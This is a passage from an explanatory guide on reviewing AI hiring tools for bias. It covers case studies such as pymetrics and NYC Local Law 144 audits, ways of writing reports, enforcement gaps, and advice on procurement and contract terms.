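The ratio of 0.786 is also too close to the 0.8 threshold to be sure which side the true ratio is on. Even with 50,000 men and 50,000 women in that salary band, plausible ratios would range from about 0.75 to 0.82. The true range is probably wider, because the same people appear in many records. Chance alone is still unlikely to have produced the gap between men and women.

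The data have other weaknesses. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender and 14.5% lack the country of origin. But the paper also reports more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, who together would make up about 97% of the records. The overall shortlisting rate for men is 11.89%, higher than the rate in any salary band, so the salary comparison must leave out many records. The paper also reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU went forward to employers, which is impossible because it would be about a fifth of one person. These figures may come from different versions of the data, but anyone who relies on them should first ask for the counts.

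Results for small groups need particular care. Analysts shortlisted ten of the 285 records for non-binary candidates. At the men's rate they would have shortlisted about 34, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The agency forwarded none of the non-binary candidates to employers, but this is weaker evidence because it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates. At that rate, a group of 285 would produce one or two people, and quite often none. Galdón-Clavell treats the findings on non-binary and foreign candidates as indicative only.

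The review could not establish what caused the gaps. The men and women may have had different qualifications, TalentClue may have ranked women lower, or analysts may have passed over women who appeared in the search results. The data included nothing about skills or experience, and the vendor did not disclose its matching logic or any fairness tests to the agency or the reviewers. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as a cause of the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. That seems too strong, since a candidate's profile may state the hours they want.

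A log of each search would have helped a lot in finding where women's share fell. Suppose women were 50% of the qualified candidates for a job, 48% of the profiles TalentClue returned and 35% of the shortlist. Most of the drop would have happened while the analyst was choosing from the results. If women were only 36% of the returned profiles, the reviewer would look at the search terms and the ranking instead.

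The reviewers were independent of both the agency and the vendor. They worked within FINDHR, an EU-funded research project whose funding conditions limited them to bias, so they flagged privacy and governance as possible risks but did not assess them. Galdón-Clavell founded Eticas, the audit firm whose method the review used. The paper recommends that employers monitor fairness continuously with help from independent firms, so Eticas could gain business if employers follow the advice. The advice may still be good, because the shortlisting ratio changed so much in five years that a single audit would have misrepresented the rest of the period.

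### The audit that pymetrics passed

Pymetrics has been the subject of three pieces of research with apparently conflicting results. They measured different things.

In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to examine how it tested its models before release. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the process. To build a model for a job, pymetrics compared the game results of 50 to 100 successful employees with those of other players. It then tested the model on a separate pool, typically more than 10,000 past players, with each sex and ethnic group equally represented. The lowest group's pass rate had to be at least 80% of the highest group's at both cut-offs clients usually used.

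The auditors read the code for seven completed models and received the data for one of them. They tried to defeat the checks by supplying misleading data about a client's employees. Sometimes the software corrected the resulting bias, and otherwise the tests detected it. The software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second person's review. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection and concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed.

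Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors published the contract and kept the right to report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that these four did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The agreed scope was narrow. The auditors did not question the four-fifths rule, test combined groups such as Black women, or ask whether the games predicted good work. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use. Their verdict was therefore based on a test of past players, who may differ from the people applying for a particular job. For example, if the White applicants for a trading job are mostly former traders and the Black applicants are mostly recent graduates,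 a model that treated both groups alike in the test pool may recommend a much larger share of the White applicants than of the Black applicants.

The auditors recognised this risk and described the yearly checks as a reasonable safeguard, but the audit did not cover those checks. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) later presented the audit as an example of accountability "done well". A buyer who read only that description might have thought somebody had tested the results for real applicants.

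### The company's own averages

Pymetrics' researchers published results for about 400,000 real candidates whom the company had assessed for 60 jobs. The average impact ratio for Black compared with White candidates was 0.93. The researchers concluded that models built to reduce disparate impact do reduce it.

The ratios varied between jobs, however, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. The average was accurate, but an employer could learn little from it about any particular job.

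### The same vendor, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed before publication but could not veto the findings.

They calculated the selection rates for all positions together, then tested each position separately with the z-test and the correction for multiple tests:

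| Group | Overall selection rate | Overall impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

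The percentages of positions are based on those with enough data to test, not all 1,746. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the affected positions as often as the most-selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how the totals could hide this. A tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and the two gaps would cancel out in the totals. The warehouse recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants a finance job.

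Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in opposite directions seem to have been rare in the real records. Dilution by positions without adverse impact probably did more to make the totals look fair. In the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, their selection rate was on average 29 percentage points below that of the most-selected group. Those positions drew about a quarter of Black applications, so the shortfall across all Black applications is only about 7 points, small enough for the overall ratio to stay above 0.8.

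Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators calculate ratios for each position. They note that the official example for New York's law appears to merge the data from different positions and employers.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications, because they could not count the 60% of applicants who had not stated their race or test positions where too few had stated it. The number of applications is probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low.

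Summaries of the study have blurred some of these distinctions. Of the Black applicants, 31% applied to positions with adverse impact. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications. The two differ because some people applied more than once. General (2026) reports in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* that earlier audits missed the disparities because they looked at hiring outcomes in aggregate. That describes the company's own analysis, but the university audit checked models individually and didn't examine hiring outcomes.

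Harver now owns pymetrics. General's article quotes no response from either company. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start fixing problems before publication and have the paper describe its efforts, but the paper describes none. The records end in 2022, so a company considering the product should ask Harver for recent results by position, including those from its yearly checks.

### Does slicing the data always produce a gap?

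A vendor could object, with some justification, that anyone who divides records finely enough will find a job that looks unfair. The study compared each group with whichever group did best in that position, and in small samples some group will be ahead by luck. Even White applicants, who had the highest selection rate overall, had an average impact ratio of only 0.96 across positions.

The test flagged 10.6% of positions for Black applicants but 0.8% for Hispanic applicants, although the two groups made up similar shares of all applicants (3.6% and 3.0%) and the researchers tested a similar number of positions for each. If small samples and repeated testing had produced the findings, the results for the two groups should have been similar. About four of the 82 positions could still be false alarms, even after the correction.

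The researchers also had a good reason to divide the records by position. US guidelines already call for assessing adverse impact separately for each job, so they didn't choose this division to make the tool look bad.

The objection is stronger against the Barcelona review. Galdón-Clavell divided the records by sector, salary, contract, education, age and origin, and reported no correction for the number of tests. The review found significant changes in women's share of the shortlist in five of the 20 sectors, and with that many tests one of them could easily be due to chance. The main results for salary and full-time work had p-values below 0.001. They would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 tests if the records were independent, but repeated entries for the same people make that less certain. The paper also doesn't explain why the salary bands divide at €15,000 and €24,000,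 and slightly different limits might have moved the ratio of 0.786 above 0.8.

A reviewer can test the objection. For the CV tool, the reviewer would randomly shuffle the group labels among the applicants for each job, then repeat the whole analysis. Because the shuffled labels are random, any gaps are due to chance. Suppose that over 1,000 shuffles, the analysis flags an average of two jobs per shuffle and never more than six. If it flags 15 in the real data, slicing alone is a very unlikely explanation. If it flags three, the vendor's objection is a good one.

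### People whom every model rejects

The pymetrics records also showed a problem that comparisons between groups can't detect. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the decisions were independent.

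Because pymetrics reuses game results, an applicant whose pattern of play scores badly with one model may also score badly with the next. Some employers shared the same model. The researchers had 495 models score a sample of 939 applicants, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic range of applications. People had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

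Some of these rejections may have been correct, but an applicant who tries ten employers probably expects ten separate judgements. An employer can't find this problem in its own records because it doesn't know where else its applicants applied, so a reviewer would need the vendor's records.

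## Writing up the findings, and what published reports leave out

Most people who rely on a review never see its data or code. The manager who decides whether to keep the CV tool reads the report, and a rejected applicant's lawyer may read it too. The report alone should give a second reviewer with the same records enough detail to repeat the main calculation.

### What a usable report contains

The example below is for a review of one employer's warehouse jobs.

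| Item | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2, which recommends applicants who score at least 60 | Readers apply the result to a different model or pass mark |
| Dates | Applications from October 2025 to September 2026; tool first used in March 2024 | Old results look current |
| Data source | This employer's recruitment records, with no pooled data | Nobody can tell whose applicants the figures describe |
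| Scope and exclusions | Leaves out office jobs and everyone the application form rejected | A result for one step looks like a result for the whole process |
| Group sizes | 1,000 men and 400 women | Readers can't judge whether chance explains a gap |
| Unknowns | 100 applicants with no recorded sex, 27 of them recommended | The figures look more complete than they are |
| Methods | Impact ratio and z-test, under a plan signed before the data arrived | Readers can't rule out a measure picked to suit the result |
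| Results with uncertainty | Ratio of 0.73 for women, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 0.90 | A rough estimate looks exact |
| Limits | No independent record of who was qualified | Readers assume that the reviewer checked error rates |
| Recommendations | Vendor to test the career-break variable by 31 January | Nobody acts |
| Reviewer's interests | Fixed fee from the employer; no other sales to either company in two years | Readers can't weigh the reviewer's incentives |

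The summary on the first page should give the counts too. For this example, it could say that the tool recommended 300 of 1,000 men and 88 of 400 women, and that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It should also include the worst result that is based on enough people, because a reader who sees only the total could miss gaps like those in the pymetrics records.

Reporting the outcomes of the applicants of unknown sex takes no extra work and is very informative. If a report omits the figure of 27, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.25, depending on the sex and outcomes of those 100 people. Including the figure lowers the highest possible ratio to 0.96, so readers can conclude that women did worse than men whatever the missing answers were.

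Recommendations should go no further than the evidence supports. A reviewer who has seen only operating records should recommend testing the likely cause before attempting any repair. Each recommendation needs a person responsible, a date and a result that would show it had worked.

### Three forms of report

New York's law requires the simplest form of report, a table of selection or scoring rates and impact ratios. The table is easy to produce, but readers have to decide for themselves what the numbers mean.

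Another form of report, modelled on financial auditing, gives the auditor's opinion on whether a company meets stated criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out 14 criteria for New York's law. Eight concern the analysis of group outcomes, three who in the company is accountable for bias, and three whether the company has assessed the risks. The company does the testing and submits evidence, which the auditor verifies, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.

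The report states whether the company met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It can also give the level of assurance. In accounting, "reasonable" assurance requires more evidence than "limited" assurance.

The framework argues for letting the company do the testing because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. It concedes that direct testing by auditors may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. All six of its authors had ties to BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits.

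A company can pass under these criteria even if the gaps are large, because the criterion on impact ratios requires it to disclose the ratios but sets no minimum. A buyer who receives only the certificate should ask for the ratios.

The assurance report that Kim and colleagues propose covers more of the organisation. The reviewer interviews people in up to six roles, from leaders to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The reviewer then uses a maturity matrix to rate each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for how the team worked and what resulted. If a part falls short, the recommendation is the description of the next level up.

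The whole system also gets one of four grades:

1. The reviewer had too little access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls below baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

Giving the lowest grade for withheld data is a good idea in any kind of review, because it stops a vendor from withholding its data and still getting a respectable result. The ratings for data and testing are more useful for judging bias than the overall grade, because the matrix gives every part equal weight.

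Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two tools. They interviewed four people about a large company's tool for tagging business documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The housing tool was the better test because the interviews about the document tool had helped shape the matrix. Six experts also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that systems improve after such a report.

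| | Table of ratios | Opinion against criteria | Assurance report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader learns | How large the gaps were | Whether the company met stated requirements | How well the company builds and runs the system |
| Likely misreading | A ratio above 0.8 proves fairness | "Passed" means small gaps | A good grade means that no group does badly |
| Best use | Comparing results from year to year | Showing compliance with a law or contract | Improving a system the company will keep for years |

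For the CV tool, the employer should ask for an opinion against the criteria in its signed plan, with the full table of ratios attached. The maturity ratings are worth paying for if the vendor will open its records and the employer expects to use the tool for several years.

### Nine disclosures for incomplete group data

Reports need extra detail when the reviewer compares possible fixes without knowing which demographic groups some people belong to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine disclosures, based on an experiment with US census survey data. The data record everyone's race and sex, so Tomar could hide some of that information from the models and see what changed.

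Each simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods of reducing bias and recommended one of the five. Hiding group data changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit on complete data with a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. (A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which rows it samples.) Publishing only the 37.3% figure would have meant blaming missing data for changes that were no more common than those between ordinary reruns.

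Another figure shrank in a similar way. One method sets a different cut-off for each group. When it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made things worse for combined groups, such as Black women, in 94.2% of cases. But few of the cases with a narrower gap met the audit's own limit on lost accuracy. Among those that did, the figure was 61.7%, which was too close to distinguish from the 55.0% produced by rerunning the ordinary model.

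The method also cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combined group. It narrowed the gap by making predictions worse for nearly everyone, which is known as levelling down.

| What the report should disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Every repair the reviewer considered | Taking a change in the list of options for a real effect |
| 2. The rule for choosing, including any limit on lost accuracy | Reading a recommendation without knowing its conditions |
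| 3. Which options gave identical predictions | Treating a new name as a new model |
| 4. How much results change on a rerun with complete data | Blaming missing data for random variation |
| 5. How many people have a recorded group | Trusting a vague claim that the data are nearly complete |
| 6. Whether some groups are missing more often | Assuming that the gaps in the data are random |
| 7. Gaps for combined groups | Missing harm behind an improvement by race or sex alone |
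| 8. Accuracy for the worst-off group and for everyone | Confusing levelling down with harm to one group |
| 9. Which group is worst off, and how often that changes | Treating an unstable ranking as settled |

Tomar says that disclosures 5, 7 and 8 largely restate what New York already requires, and knows of no other standard that includes 3, 4 or 9. The first three disclosures don't apply if the reviewer is only measuring the CV tool as it stands, but they become important when the vendor tries 50 new versions and recommends one.

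The finding about missing data shouldn't reassure hiring reviewers much. Tomar hid people's group membership while building the models but used complete records to measure the results. Hiring reviewers usually lack that information when they measure results, and the missing data can change the impact ratio itself. Tomar also hasn't tested the standard with the regulators and buyers it is meant to help.

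### What New York's published audits contain

New York's law has produced the largest public collection of these reports. Gerchick and colleagues gathered every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports cover 116 audits of particular tools and positions, conducted by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, wrote more than half of the reports.

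| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date for the tool's first use, although the law requires one | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| No identifiable auditor | 3.4% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons involving race or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women. These findings are compatible with those of an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which sound more favourable because 96% of the 386 ratios it examined were above 0.8. If each report gives 20 ratios and each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of reports will contain at least one that is. A vendor could quote the percentage of ratios above 0.8 and a critic the percentage of audits with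 at least one below it, so readers should check whether a percentage refers to ratios or to audits.

An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible under the law's definition, which divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group. It appears when an auditor uses a different group as the reference. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a small group (nine of 15 people), 50% of a large group and 42% of a third group. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the small group is the reference. If the large group is the reference, the third group's ratio is 0.84 and the small group's is 1.2. Excluding the small group may be sensible, but the auditor has to disclose it in the report, because the choice determines whether the third group's ratio falls below four-fifths.

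In several audits, far more applicants lacked group data than had it. The bounds calculated earlier show that many ratios reported as above 0.8 could be below it. The smallest groups often had no reported ratio because of the law's 2% rule. This most often affected Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

The source of the data was often unclear as well. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, including the randomly generated scores described earlier. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. When auditors pooled records, readers often had no way of knowing how much came from the employer that posted the report.

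Some results also appeared more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted a report on tools from the vendor HireVue. The four reports contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same analyses. This may be legitimate, because the law allows employers to share pooled data, but a reader might mistake the reports for four independent confirmations.

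Other reports contained arithmetic errors, such as a selection rate that didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table. A reader with a calculator can check for these in a few minutes.

The yearly updates had gaps too. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Readers therefore can't tell much about the age of a report's evidence from its publication date.

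### Reports that nobody can find

Employers must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of their website, but there is no public register. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue.

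These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. Some don't use a covered tool, and others have decided theirs falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, another obstacle was that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender.

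The published reports may also be unrepresentative. An employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or give its score so little weight that the law no longer applies, and the result might never become public. It is hard to know how often that happens.

Even posted reports can disappear. Employers and auditors often put a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erases the earlier results. One report vanished before the researchers had finished checking their data, so they left it out. They recommend a central register, permanent copies, a standard machine-readable format, and registration of an audit before an employer starts using a tool. In the meantime, a buyer can save a dated copy of every report it relies on.

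### Who checks the audits

DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed gave it no new resources to make up for this. The agency has relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know enough about a tool to file one.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP.

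Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company may account for several of them. Even so, the difference between one and 17 suggests that passing the city's check shouldn't reassure a company much. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an existing audit complies, including one that a vendor supplied.

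DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely on complaints. The low number of complaints is weak support for that view because most test calls were misrouted. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate all of the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

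*Auditing Work* concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. When Gerchick and colleagues published the paper in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law, although employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an AI strategy that emphasises using existing laws. WilmerHale reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division for complex investigations. Its priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of these new resources will go to bias audits.

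### Publication, confidentiality and privilege

Publishing a report lets outsiders catch mistakes that the client and auditor missed, as Gerchick and colleagues did. It also lets buyers compare vendors and gives a company a reason to fix a bad result before the next report. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that most audits stay private, often because of confidentiality agreements, and argues that readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, with no better way to check either one.

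Companies have some good reasons for keeping parts of a report private. Publishing test CVs lets vendors train on them. Small counts can identify people. If a table shows that the tool rejected both applicants who use a wheelchair, their colleagues may know who they are. The most serious worry is that companies will search less thoroughly for problems if they have to publish everything they find.

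A public report can avoid most of these difficulties. It needs the version, dates, methods, group sizes, results and limits, but not the source code, individual records or private test cases. Reviewers can merge very small groups, or give a range instead of a count, and say where they have done so. A company could also run informal checks throughout the year and agree to publish only the formal review, if it commits to this before seeing the result.

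Legal privilege is harder to reconcile with openness. In the United States, privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers work with outside lawyers on a "privileged review" of their current audits, to find and fix gaps before a regulator finds them. This may encourage employers to look frankly for faults.

Legal privilege doesn't generally protect the underlying hiring records, and a company that wants to use a review in its defence will usually have to disclose it. That matters in California, where a court can consider how well an employer tested its tool. A privileged review also can't replace the public summary that New York requires. It is sensible for the reviewer to write a factual report for publication and for a lawyer to write separate advice on what the findings mean in court. If the company keeps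 the whole review privileged, it shouldn't advertise that an independent reviewer has examined the tool, because nobody can check what the reviewer found.

### Claims that a tool is free of bias

Some companies claim far more than their reviews support. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. Another report used only test data but displayed every result in green, labelled "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when group data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. News coverage also misdescribed the law, which sets no pass mark, as requiring proof that hiring software was free of bias.

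No test can support a claim of zero bias. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 1, but because of chance, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.14. The test also doesn't measure bias by ethnicity or disability, in other jobs, or in the next version of the tool.

Such claims can break consumer protection law. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim, or for its claim that the software was among the most accurate on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company actually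 used images of about 100,000 people, and that tests by NIST, the US standards institute, undermined its claims.

IntelliVision settled. According to the FTC, the final order bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, and the proposed order specifically covered performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The case is also a warning for hiring vendors, because the complaint focused on the lack of evidence. A vendor can face a complaint over an unsupported claim even if nobody has measured its product's bias.

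A vendor can still advertise a good result if the claim covers only what the review tested. It could say, "In a review of 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs in 2026, version 4.2 recommended 30% of men and 30% of women. The review did not test for bias by ethnicity, age or disability." The vendor should link to the full report and withdraw the claim when it releases a version that the reviewer hasn't tested.

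## Using a review when choosing and contracting a vendor

A company thinking of buying the CV tool may receive a review that the vendor commissioned. Even a good report describes applicants to other employers, so the buyer has to work out how far the findings apply to its own applicants.

### Whether the review applies to this buyer

| Question | Why it matters | What to request if the answer is no or unclear |
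|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer test the version now on sale? | An update can change or reverse a gap | The same tests on the current version |
| Did the employers in the review use the tool as the buyer would? | A score that rejects people automatically matters more than one that recruiters rarely open | Results from employers that use it the same way |
| Are their applicants similar to the buyer's? | Groups may differ in experience in one labour market and not in another | A trial on the buyer's own applications |
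| Did they use the buyer's cut-off? | A gap can widen among the top scorers | Ratios at the buyer's cut-off |
| Did much of the data come from comparable employers? | Large customers can swamp small ones in a pool | Separate figures for similar employers |
| Did someone other than the vendor pay and set the scope? | A vendor can leave out tests it expects to fail | The engagement letter, and any other reviews of the product |
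| Did the reviewer include every relevant job and group? | The missing ones may be those the buyer cares about | Counts for everything left out |

Some of these problems are easy to fix. A vendor that kept its scores can recalculate the ratios at a new cut-off within a day. But if the buyer's applicants differ from the people the vendor has already scored, its existing records won't show how the tool treats those applicants.

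Pooled data needs particular care because it can hide a disparity at employers like the buyer. Suppose a hospital reads a review in which hospitals supplied 2% of the applications, and equal numbers of men and women applied both to hospitals and to other employers. At the other employers, the tool selected 50% of men and 45.5% of women, a ratio of 0.91. At the hospitals, it selected 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.6. The pooled ratio is still 0.90.

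### How a stricter cut-off changes the ratio

Suppose instead that the vendor reports a pooled ratio of 0.90 for women, and that the employers in the pool interviewed everyone who scored at least 60. The buyer has more applicants than it can interview, so it plans to use a cut-off of 75.

In this invented example, men's scores average 66 and women's average 64. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how many of 10,000 men and 10,000 women would pass.

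| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7,257 | 6,554 | 0.903 |
| 65 | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.853 |
| 70 | 3,446 | 2,743 | 0.796 |
| 75 | 1,841 | 1,357 | 0.737 |
| 80 | 808 | 548 | 0.678 |

The average gap is only two points, and at a cut-off of 60 most men and women pass. At higher cut-offs, the same gap makes a bigger proportional difference to pass rates, so the ratio falls below 0.8 at about 70. Lowering the buyer's cut-off from 75 to 70 would nearly double the number of people to interview, and the ratio would still be slightly below 0.8.

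A stricter cut-off doesn't always lower the ratio. If women's scores averaged 64.8 with a standard deviation of 12, the ratio at 60 would again be 0.90, but at 75 it would be 1.07, because more women would have very high scores. The pooled figure is compatible with either case, so the buyer needs the counts at its own cut-off, or a table of each group's scores in narrow bands.

### Asking for evidence in the tender

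A buyer has the most influence while several vendors are competing for the contract. City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) described how the process of inviting bids determined whether a system's effects on society counted in the choice of vendor. If the invitation doesn't mention bias, the people scoring the bids may have nowhere to record how well each vendor addresses it.

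The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has written documents that other buyers can copy. Its template handbook, Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, tells agencies to send a questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, with the tender and require every bidder to complete it. An expert then asks further questions.

The handbook's questions about training data cover what the vendor used, how often it adds more, and whether the data represent the communities the system covers. Its questions about outputs cover how accuracy varies, what biases the tool has, and whether the vendor or an independent party has studied its bias or disparate impact. The agency then asks to see the study, including its methods and results. Bidders must disclose any AI they propose to use even if the tender doesn't ask for it, which would cover a recruitment platform with a scoring feature.

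A vendor could answer most of these questions in general terms. For the CV tool, the buyer should add some that call for a number or a document:

- How many applicants from each group scored in each five-point band, by type of job?
- Which sectors supplied the records in the review, and what share came from each?
- What has changed in the model since the reviewer collected the data?
- Which bias reviews has the vendor commissioned in the past three years, including unpublished ones?
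- Does the vendor use the tool for its own hiring, and with what results?
- Will it let the buyer's reviewer test the tool before anyone signs?

The buyer should also check the answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who worked for vendors or public bodies. Governments often wanted the forms for assessing risk, while vendors often treated them as marketing. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition keeps a registry of completed forms, but it mainly checks that they are complete, so a listing is weak evidence that the answers are true.

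Vendors had reasons to be vague, including legal risk and fear of helping competitors. Kuehnert and colleagues still see the forms as a useful way to start a conversation, to be followed by third-party evaluation or other testing.

### Scoring the answers

The handbook gives an example scoring system with ten topics, each worth up to five points. On studies and transparency, a vendor gets full marks for independent studies, transparent methods and representative training data, and one point if it has no studies. Under these criteria, a vendor gains points for having a study, whatever the study found, so one that openly reports a ratio of 0.6 could score as well as one that reports 0.95.

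Adding up the topic scores can also hide a serious weakness. If a vendor gets five points on eight topics but only one on each of the two that deal most directly with bias, its total is 42 out of 50, which beats the 40 of a vendor that gets four points on everything. The handbook leaves the scoring method to each agency, so a buyer can set a minimum score for the bias topics and reject any bid below it.

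The buyer should score the evidence by how closely it matches the intended use. For the CV tool, an unsupported statement might earn no points, a summary that gives no counts might earn one, and a full review of employers unlike the buyer might earn three. Only results from similar employers at the buyer's cut-off would earn five. The buyer should score the size of the gaps separately.

### A trial on the buyer's own data

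The buyer can resolve many of the remaining doubts by running last year's applications through the two best bidders' tools, using its own job descriptions and cut-off. Recruiters shouldn't see the scores, so that the trial doesn't affect anyone's chances. A lawyer should check that the buyer may reuse the applications this way, and the trial agreement should forbid the vendors to train on them.

At the pass rates in the example with a cut-off of 75, the buyer would need about 900 men and 900 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A small employer could share a trial with similar companies or rely more on paired tests.

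The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, written for criminal justice agencies, recommends independent validation of the vendor's performance claims and, for systems that pose a substantial risk, a pilot with success criteria. The buyer should write the criteria before it sees any scores. For the CV tool, the criteria might require a ratio of at least 0.8 at the real cut-off for every large group of jobs, unless the buyer can justify the gap. They should also require evidence that the tool picks qualified people.

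A trial on old applications won't show how recruiters react to the scores, so the buyer should repeat the analysis after a few months of real use.

### Award conditions and contract terms

The buyer can name a preferred bidder but make the award conditional on a successful trial, delivery of the full review, and a tested fix for any fault already found. Once the contract is signed, the vendor has less reason to hurry with a fix it has promised for the next release.

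The Council's guide lists terms an agency should put in the contract. The right-hand column shows how a buyer of the CV tool could make them more specific.

| Subject | What the guide recommends | Possible term for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access for auditors, and audit rights for independent experts if the risk is substantial | A test account, scores and version history within ten working days of a request |
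| Model changes | Notice of any change, and a right to refuse updates that alter the risk | 60 days' notice, including changes to another company's underlying model |
| Repeat tests | New validation after updates | The same test CVs on the old and new versions before the switch |
| Repairs | Disclosure of known bias and how the vendor is reducing it | An explanation within 30 days of a failed test and a tested repair within 90, with no fee for the feature until then |
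| Liability | Compensation from the vendor for civil rights violations that the system causes | The same, backed by insurance |
| Exit | Termination for convenience, poor performance or concerns about rights | No penalty, and a full export of scores and decisions |

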